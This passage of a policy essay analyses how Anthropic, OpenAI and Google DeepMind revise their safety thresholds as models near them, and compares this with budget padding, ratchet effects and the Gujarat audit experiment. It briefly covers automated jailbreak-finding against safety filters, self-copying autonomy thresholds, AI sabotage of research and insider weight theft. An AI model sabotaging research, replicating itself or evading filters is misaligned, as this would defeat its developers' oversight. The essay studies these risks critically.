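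These goals resemble the budgets that Merchant and Manzoni studied, which managers nearly always met. But Anthropic disclosed how easy it expected the goals to be, which a plant manager who pads her budget doesn't do. If a company publishes its confidence in meeting each goal, readers can give it less credit for the easy ones and, after enough results, check whether it reported its confidence honestly. A company that met nearly all its "moderate confidence" goals would probably be understating what it could do.

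The data retention report shows how a goal can lose its force after the company has met it. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic said it would set new Roadmap goals based on the report, but the details also allowed it to announce that it would not. In May it announced that it would not, saying that it had started a major project on data retention and that its internal processes would push the work forward. They may do so, but the Roadmap exists because Anthropic believes public goals help a company do things that its ordinary processes might not.

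The jailbreak goal is better evidence of good execution. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its filters, and its goal was to develop an internal method that could match or beat the hundreds of people who took part. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. The system did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months, and Anthropic met the goal almost three months early.

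Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result, but stating the test in advance left it less room to redefine success. Early success could still mean that the goal was easier than the company had thought. AI improved quickly during 2026, so a task that looked difficult in February may have become much easier by October. The goal also covered only finding weaknesses in the filters, not fixing them.

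Anthropic was less successful with a goal about Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It kept the published version up to date and added the constitution to its tests of new models. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, but stopped running this check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its own arguments for the models' good behaviour less thoroughly than it had intended. In October it retired the goal while it reconsidered which goals would be most useful.

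Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but it can be a mistake if the check was too weak to find anything. Anthropic's openness about what it hadn't done counts in its favour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it dropped the goal because the goal was unhelpful or because it was hard.

One of the moonshot projects shows how quickly a company's view of what is achievable can change. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. These plans may be less ambitious than the move it doubted in May, but they suggest that early judgments about what is out of reach deserve some suspicion.

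Some of the newer goals are easy to meet by design. Anthropic has promised that by January 15, 2027, it will either publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can fail only by doing neither.

The deadline for Anthropic's most important security goal may be too late. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but its Roadmap also says that its models might be able to automate the work of leading research teams as soon as early 2027. The improvements aren't on the list of goals that Anthropic expects to have mostly finished by then. If the models arrive that early, Anthropic could meet its deadline and still complete the improvements months after they were needed.

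### The dispute over the promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Karnofsky's account of how this promise put pressure on risk assessments is an argument for dropping it. But the promise created pressure because it would have been expensive to keep, which is also what made it a commitment. Critics therefore worry that Anthropic removed the commitment along with the pressure.

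GovAI argues that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public criticism and possibly a response from regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report calling the risk unacceptable and release the model anyway, which GovAI expects to attract much less attention. GovAI also fears that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports and roadmaps. It says Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", since the company sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

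Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and sees almost no meaningful commitments left on the release of models. As he puts it, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He sees some value in the risk reports, the Roadmap and the requirement that certain people approve major advances. The Future of Life Institute says that companies' frameworks in general have "weak teeth" and has urged Anthropic to reverse part of the February rewrite.

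Karnofsky replies that the promise was never as firm as people thought. The old policy had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. He doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he would rather companies admit this now than abandon their promises later. GovAI had also thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason it was less worried than other critics.

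The old policy differed from the new one even though it had an escape clause. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Using the escape clause would have required Anthropic to announce and defend its decision, but under the new policy it can proceed with weaker safeguards without doing anything so conspicuous.

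Some people asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky answers that waiting would have left staff with two incompatible sets of goals and taught other companies that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, because the evidence would probably have been too ambiguous to show that the risk was high.

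He makes a similar case against Anthropic pausing alone. He thinks that in the current political climate a pause would make the company look alarmist, while its competitors took the opportunity to raise money and recruit staff. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to justify a commitment. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which gives outsiders no commitment to rely on.

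GovAI cautiously favours the rewrite. It says Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind its competitors, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. GovAI therefore prefers that Anthropic dropped the promise openly. But Anthropic could have replaced it with smaller promises it could realistically keep. GovAI suggests a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability.

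GovAI also argues that if competition prevents Anthropic from acting alone, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should have the authority to block or deter dangerous releases. That partly answers the criticism, although publishing a proposal demands much less of a company than pausing would.

The break-even model helps explain why reasonable people disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old promise set a target of 100 with a 0.1 probability of holding, and the Roadmap sets a target of 40 with a 0.8 probability. The average is 10 for the old promise and 32 for the Roadmap, which would make Anthropic right to switch. But if safeguards weaker than 80 are useless against the most dangerous attackers, the Roadmap offers no protection from them, whereas the old promise offered a one-in-ten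 chance of it. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest if modest safeguards reduce the risk a little at a time, which is how he says he generally thinks about it, and the critics' case is strongest if some dangers require a level of protection that no company will reach unless forced to.

OpenAI's partial pause over Astra in August 2026 is some evidence against Karnofsky's low expectations. The pause was much less than the years of delay he feared for Anthropic, and OpenAI was under other pressures too. Still, it suggests that a threat to stop work can influence a company when the safeguards it needs are achievable.

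We can't tell from the jailbreak protections which part of the old policy mattered. Karnofsky credits the public goal and company leaders' support, and says the old policy never really made staff put safety goals above everything else. But when Anthropic built the protections, its policy also required them for launching new models. The Roadmap keeps the public goal without that requirement, so the difficult goals due in 2027 will be a better test of whether a public goal is enough.

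## When a threshold is changed as models approach it

A public goal can test a company only if it stays in place until the company reaches it. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their frameworks. Some of these revisions fixed mistakes, but others made a threshold harder to cross when a model was already close to it.

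### The ratchet effect

Suppose the plant manager earns $10 for every unit she makes above her target, and the division head sets each month's target at the previous month's output. If she makes one extra unit in May, she earns another $10. But that raises her June target by one unit, so the same June output earns her $10 less. Over the two months she gains nothing from the extra unit, and she has good reason not to make it. The tendency of good results to raise the next target is called the ratchet effect.

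The sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a machine operator in the 1940s and described the work in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). Workers on well-paid jobs stopped producing once they had earned a certain amount, sometimes hours before the end of a shift, because they expected management to cut the rate for any job that paid more.

Researchers have found similar patterns in company records. Leone and Rock (2002) found that business units' budgets at a large corporation rose more after a good year than they fell after an equally bad one. In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found that store managers who had sold well in the first three quarters tended to sell less in the last, which kept down their targets for the next year.

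Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains an ordinary ratchet, since the company promises to set new goals when it meets the old ones. Staff who expect a harder goal after every success could have a reason to work more slowly. But the company met its jailbreak goal almost three months early, so there is no sign of this yet.

Raising a production target makes the manager's job harder, but raising a capability threshold makes the developer's obligations lighter, because the developer has to act only when a model reaches it. The developer also raises its own threshold, whereas the division head raises the manager's target against her wishes. Suppose a developer's threshold is 60 and its latest model scores 58. The developer moves the threshold to 70, and when the next model scores 69, it moves the threshold to 80. Each change may have a sensible reason, but if the developer keeps doing this,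 no model will ever cross the threshold, however dangerous the models become.

### Telling a correction from padding

Outsiders rarely see the evidence that would show whether a change is justified, but they can ask four questions about it:

1. Did the company already know the relevant test results? It is harder to tailor a rule to a model that doesn't exist yet.
2. Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it? Some changes do both.
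3. Would people have accepted the reason earlier, when no model was near the threshold? If the reason depends on new evidence, the company should be able to say what the evidence is.
4. Who approved the change, and could they realistically have refused?

One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals, a security study, was due on May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 because it wanted to put the staff and money into broader security improvements first, which it thought would do more for safety. Anthropic extended the deadline late and approved the change alone, but a sensible outsider might well have accepted its reason in February.

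Changing a threshold as models approach it is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. A developer learns most about a threshold by testing models that are near it, so honest corrections will tend to come late too. Developers also notice that a threshold is too strict as soon as it might stop a release, but they may not notice that one is too lenient until something goes wrong. Even a scrupulous company would therefore loosen the thresholds its models are approaching more often than it tightened them.

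The answer to the fourth question is much the same for all of Anthropic's changes, since the company's own board approves them and no outsider can veto them. Any assessment of these changes therefore depends mostly on the other three questions.

### The first big revision

Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests and faster work on safeguards, but doesn't automatically require the stronger ones. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some limit in place while it learned more about the danger, and had since concluded that abilities at this level did not call for the stronger safeguards.

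This change looks like a correction, because it seems to have come at least seven months before a model would have made it convenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and still treated it as one the company's models had yet to reach. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, which covers some of the same danger.

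The October revision also extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. When it announced the change, it also disclosed that it had missed the old deadline by three days. The delay was trivial, and the complaint about rushed tests would have been reasonable before the deadline passed, but the company still relaxed a rule it had just broken. The longer interval also matters more as progress speeds up, because models can improve more in six months than they used to.

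Another change removed a safety margin. Under Anthropic's first policy, testing was supposed to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute is the amount of computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic repeated its tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round would still be below the danger level in the next.

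Anthropic found that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict a model's future abilities with any confidence. The new policy called for informal estimates instead. These problems were a good reason to distrust the number six, but less of a reason to drop it, because people who don't know where a danger begins usually need a larger margin.

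The same revision introduced a rule that proved stricter in practice. Anthropic now had to show that a model was well short of a threshold, and under version 2.2 it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show this confidently for Claude Opus 4, so it activated stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company that wanted only to loosen its thresholds is unlikely to have taken on that burden of proof.

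### Insiders and the security standard

Eight days before Anthropic activated those safeguards, it reduced the threats that one of them, the ASL-3 standard for protecting a model's weights from theft, had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders outside the standard's scope were employees working for a highly sophisticated state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any employee whom a state had compromised.

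Anthropic gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. It also thought few employees would be able to steal a model. For automated research, the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally wouldn't involve stolen weights.

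The argument is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed which attackers the standard should cover and included these insiders. Holden Karnofsky has since said that stopping skilled colleagues with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that Anthropic may also have changed the standard because it couldn't meet it as written, a reason the changelog doesn't mention.

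Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. Its timing makes it one of the hardest of the company's changes to defend. It would be padding if the company's own evidence showed that insiders posed a serious danger with models of this kind, but no such evidence is public.

### The new trigger for novel weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for AI that helps create new chemical or biological weapons. It already treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold. On May 26, 2026, it rewrote the higher threshold, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set out three months earlier.

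| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
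| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is more permissive because it counts fewer kinds of help. A model that saved a weapons team a year of work might have helped it significantly, but wouldn't cross the new threshold unless it also spared the team from having to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Under the equivalent threshold in 2025, substantially speeding up a state's existing weapons programme could have been enough.

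The new wording is stricter in two other ways. It extends to less destructive weapons, and it sets 2023 as the fixed date for comparison. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the previous one and find that each added only a little.

Anthropic said that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This explanation is too brief to show whether the company had learned anything new. The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic published its technical report on a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, two days later and presumably had most of the test results when it changed the threshold. According to hugobowne's summary, in *CB Threat Models*, of Anthropic's assessment, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could already give information that saved even experts substantial time.

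In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models might give significant help to the relevant threat actors but didn't meet the new threshold, as The Next Web noted. The models may therefore have fit the old threshold's central phrase, but they wouldn't necessarily have crossed that threshold, because it also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

Crossing the threshold would have required little more from Anthropic under its own plan. The company had planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, and it did this for Mythos 5 even though it concluded that the model did not reach the threshold, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* (2026). But Anthropic would also have had to discuss whether it met the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold, which probably include protecting model weights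 from much stronger attackers. Changing the threshold may have spared it an embarrassing admission that its security fell short of that recommendation.

Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but he worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. A team might have most of the skills it needs but be stuck on a single problem. One useful answer could then matter a great deal, even if the model could not replace an expert.

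The new threshold is also hard to test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably fell below the threshold, but finds that the verdict depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons.

One automated test may also have underestimated the model. On an RNA sequence design task, people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that the tokens cost about $50 and that the people had two to ten times as many resources. They asked Anthropic to show how the score would change if the model could do more work.

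The answers to the four questions are therefore mixed. The change came late and mainly loosened the rule, but it tightened other parts, and Anthropic strengthened its protections anyway. Without a fuller explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the change was a correction or padding.

### The moving target for automated research

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower one covered a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, and the higher one covered a model that could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold, version 3.0 of the policy took effect without that threshold.

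The removal saved Anthropic little work, but it took away an early warning. The company already had the security that a crossing would have required, and in its new risk reports it discusses the danger of models pursuing harmful goals whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 suggests that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

The remaining threshold was for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

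The policy illustrates this with a year in which companies use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient with it, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the speed of progress means an 81-fold increase in a single year.

The choice between the two readings mattered because Claude Opus 4.6 might already have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading. In February, the median estimate was that the model had doubled productivity at Anthropic. The estimates were rough, and the original wording fits Anthropic's reading better, so the company was probably clarifying what it had always meant, but the clarification also ruled out the reading that would have caused it the most trouble.

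Anthropic rewrote the threshold again on July 8. It is now met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal speed, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic explained that the July change settled whether AI would meet the threshold by making up for a slowdown. To illustrate with invented numbers, progress might have fallen to half its usual speed because researchers had already made the easy discoveries, but AI tools kept it at the usual speed. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been without those tools, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because AI might continue only to offset the slowdown. It said the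 threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

This is a better explanation than the one for novel weapons, because readers can follow the problem and judge the solution. But the change came one week before July 15, the cut-off date for the August risk report, and it excluded a case that might soon have arisen. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company saw signs of acceleration.

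Other evidence suggested that models were still some way from fully replacing Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic tested whether its models could find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved, excluding problems that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Model 2, an internal model, scored 62.8 percent, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

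The company also regards doubled progress as an early warning. It is most worried about effective compute increasing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, according to Mowshowitz's account of the August report. If doubling means roughly an 81-fold increase, the threshold leaves a large safety margin. But less extreme acceleration could also be dangerous, and the warning is useful only if it leaves the company time to respond.

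### November 2026

On November 5, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a public share sale, to say that it had met the threshold. An earlier amendment had warned that the company "may imminently meet" it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In its technical report on Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the announcement, the company said it didn't consider that model to have crossed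 the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the July wording allows Anthropic to act on what it expects.

This was an obvious moment for Anthropic to change the threshold again, but on December 2 it still listed the July version as the newest. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security work catch up. If Anthropic always moved the limit away from its models, it would have changed the threshold again instead of pausing.

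Other pressures may have encouraged Anthropic to announce the crossing. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus, so understating the pace of progress is riskier there than in a voluntary safety report. Some investors may also have seen the announcement as good news about the company's technology. If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic recognised the crossing several months late.

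The announcement also exposed a gap in the policy, which can require Anthropic to commission an outside review when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected to make, although its newest released model fell short. The policy doesn't make clear whether such a decision is enough to require the review.

Several of Anthropic's other changes tightened its policy. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. The July revision required the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but guaranteed fewer employees a completely unredacted copy. Under the policy, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. Most of the tightening concerned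 oversight, or dangers that models were not yet close to posing, while most of the loosening concerned rules that were about to apply.

### OpenAI and the rival's release

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The first version rated models as low, medium, high or critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

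The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with this danger through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Persuasion is unlike the sudden, irreversible disasters that the framework mainly concerns, but that was also true in 2023, when OpenAI chose to include it. OpenAI had since rated several models medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release, so dropping the category removed a limit that its models were approaching.

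The rewrite also raised one threshold for biological weapons. In the first version, a model reached the high level if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In the second, help for experts counted only at the critical level, and only for highly dangerous new threats. Anthropic's change of May 2026 was similar in that it also required more before help for already skilled people would count.

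OpenAI's April version kept the high threshold that its models were closest to crossing, which covered helping novices make known biological threats. In February 2025 the company had said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this. In July it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached the threshold, although it had no definite proof. Like Anthropic, OpenAI loosened a rule in one place and took a precaution in another.

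The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a danger if another company releases a model with high or critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

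The clause does well on timing and on its reason, because OpenAI published the clause and the reason for it before needing to use it. It is weaker on approval, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 80 on an invented scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 40. OpenAI could argue that dangerous users will go to the rival, and reduce its own safeguards to 45. OpenAI would still be more careful than the rival, but the rival's weaker safeguards would have set the standard for both companies.

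The argument is sound in some cases, such as when anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's version may then inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. The argument is less convincing if the rival's model is harder to use, somewhat less capable or available for only a short time, and OpenAI has a lot of room to be optimistic when it judges such differences. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when Astra reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, so any new cyber threshold will need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's late changes.

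### Google DeepMind's versions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, made major revisions in February and September 2025, and released version 3.1 in April 2026. In the first version, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The 2025 versions gave no such intervals, so the company could decide when to test as well as where to set its alert thresholds.

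The company also changed its weapons thresholds. The first version had one threshold for helping non-experts develop known biological threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. In 2025 the company replaced them with a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers more kinds of weapon but no longer gives a separate warning about help for experts. The company also dropped its numerical example of accelerated AI research. Both changes made it harder for outsiders to say that a model had crossed a threshold.

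In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Because two well-informed companies made opposite decisions about closely related dangers, it is hard to argue that the science required either change.

### Serious but not literal

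Mowshowitz describes thresholds like these as "serious but not literal", and the record supports him on both points. Anthropic extended its protections for Mythos 5 although it judged that the model fell short of the threshold, and it narrowed two triggers as its models approached them.

He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about which models to release and when. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He doubts that our civilisation knows how to make if-then commitments work.

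Companies can reply that the early thresholds were too poorly specified to be followed literally. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, according to its post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its staff had to guess which abilities would matter in models that did not yet exist. This defence is more credible because Anthropic later needed three attempts in five months to define a doubling of progress for its research threshold.

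The defence is strongest for changes like the autonomy checkpoint, where Anthropic admitted a specific misjudgment before the rule would have affected a model. It doesn't explain why the company excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before activating it, since that rule was already clear enough to apply.

What a company led people to expect also matters. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic who had often discussed the policy with Anthropic's employees recalled them saying that they would revise it as they learned what worked. He didn't recall them saying that it depended on what competitors did. Outsiders had therefore already accepted learning more about a danger as a reason to change a threshold, whereas a company that cites pressure from its rivals is asking them to accept a new reason.

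## Whether outside audits reduce padding

When a company changes a threshold late and explains little, outsiders have to guess what its own evidence showed. An auditor with access to the test logs and internal memos could check. But auditors do several different jobs, not all of which would reduce padding.

### Procedure, test and threshold

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedures, whether its test results are accurate, and whether its threshold is set at the right level. The padded rule in the earlier example has a danger level of 60, a trigger of 75 and a test that reads 10 points low.

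Suppose a company's latest model has a true ability of 80 but scores 70 on the test, and the company announces that the model is below the threshold. An auditor who checks procedure asks whether staff ran the test on time, whether the right executives signed the report, and whether the company published it. The company did all of this, so it passes the audit and keeps its 25 points of slack.

An auditor reruns the test more thoroughly, and the model scores 80. This removes the 10 points of slack in the test, and the company now has to strengthen its safeguards. But a model with a true ability of 74, well past the danger level, would still pass the audit.

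To find the remaining 15 points, an auditor has to ask where the figure of 75 came from. She needs the scientists' evidence and the freedom to say the threshold is too high. If her job is only to compare the company with its own published policy, she must certify that a model at 74 complies. The certificate would be accurate but could do harm, because many readers would take it to mean the model is safe.

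Outside audits of a company's tests can still help indirectly with padding in the threshold. A company that can no longer hide slack in its tests has to put it in the published threshold, where outsiders can at least see the number.

Anthropic has promised a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. Under its policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can't detect slack of either kind. Under separate rules in the policy, external reviewers of risk reports are asked whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether they disagree with its main claims. They aren't specifically asked whether the thresholds are in the right place, but they can raise the question.

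METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report criticized where Anthropic had set its threshold. Anthropic had argued that its model couldn't fully automate research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. METR agreed with the first claim but recorded its view of the second as "uncertain", because the danger could arise before full automation. Anthropic was not required to act on this criticism.

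### The auditors of Gujarat

Audits can go badly wrong even when their only task is to measure accurately, as happened with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. At these plants, a private auditor chosen and paid by the plant visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

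Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements at the prices they charged. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

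Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try out a different system. Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half the plants at random for the new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

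1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
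4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors didn't know about these visits in advance, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

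Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Auditors put 73 percent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range. They apparently chose numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

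The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

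Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. It had used such penalties recently, disconnecting about one plant in ten from utilities in the year before the experiment.

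The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't introduce it at random. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A back-check gives an auditor only a weak reason to be accurate if plants can still reward leniency with repeat business, and a flat fee does little if the plant can secretly pay the auditor more.

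### What Gujarat can't say about thresholds

The government had set the pollution limits, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates, and the auditors only had to measure against them, not judge whether they were right. Duflo and colleagues considered whether officials might have set lenient limits that plants could narrowly meet. If so, real readings would have clustered just below the limits, but the back-checks showed that they didn't.

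Unlike the Gujarat plants, an AI developer can change its own limit. If the plants had been able to set theirs, many could have passed an honest audit without reducing their pollution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that independent assignment, central payment and repeat tests lead auditors to report measurements more truthfully, but it is no evidence that these measures make a self-set threshold stricter.

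Even the lesson about measurement needs some adjustment for AI. Engineers using the same instruments should get similar readings from a chimney, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model, depending on how hard they try to draw out its abilities. If a second team repeated a random sample of a developer's tests, it could still reveal that the first team had hardly tried.

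Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI developers. Dozens of audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and some already work with several developers. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas a reviewer who finds slack in an AI company's threshold can usually only publish the finding.

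### When checking backfires

Checking on people can also make them less cooperative. Falk and Kosfeld showed this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment unrelated to budgets. Each participant had 120 points and could give any number of them to a partner, who would receive double. The partner could either leave the choice open or first impose a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, participants gave an average of 17.5 if the partner imposed it and about 23 if the partner didn't. Many saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

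In budgeting experiments, closer monitoring has had mixed effects. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that managers reported less honestly when headquarters had precise information about their costs than when it had rough information. They reasoned that a manager can pad a little and still seem honest when the information is rough, but has to give up nearly all the padding to seem as honest when it is precise, and may decide that isn't worth the money. According to Batt's review of budgeting research, Abdel-Rahim and Stevens later found the opposite, so this result is far from settled.

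These experiments suggest that audits might lead safety staff at AI developers to ask what the auditor would accept instead of whether a model is dangerous. This danger is greatest with weak audits, because staff would see them as a sign of distrust but could still cheat without being caught. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, too, a higher minimum did less damage, partly because it left people less room to hold back.

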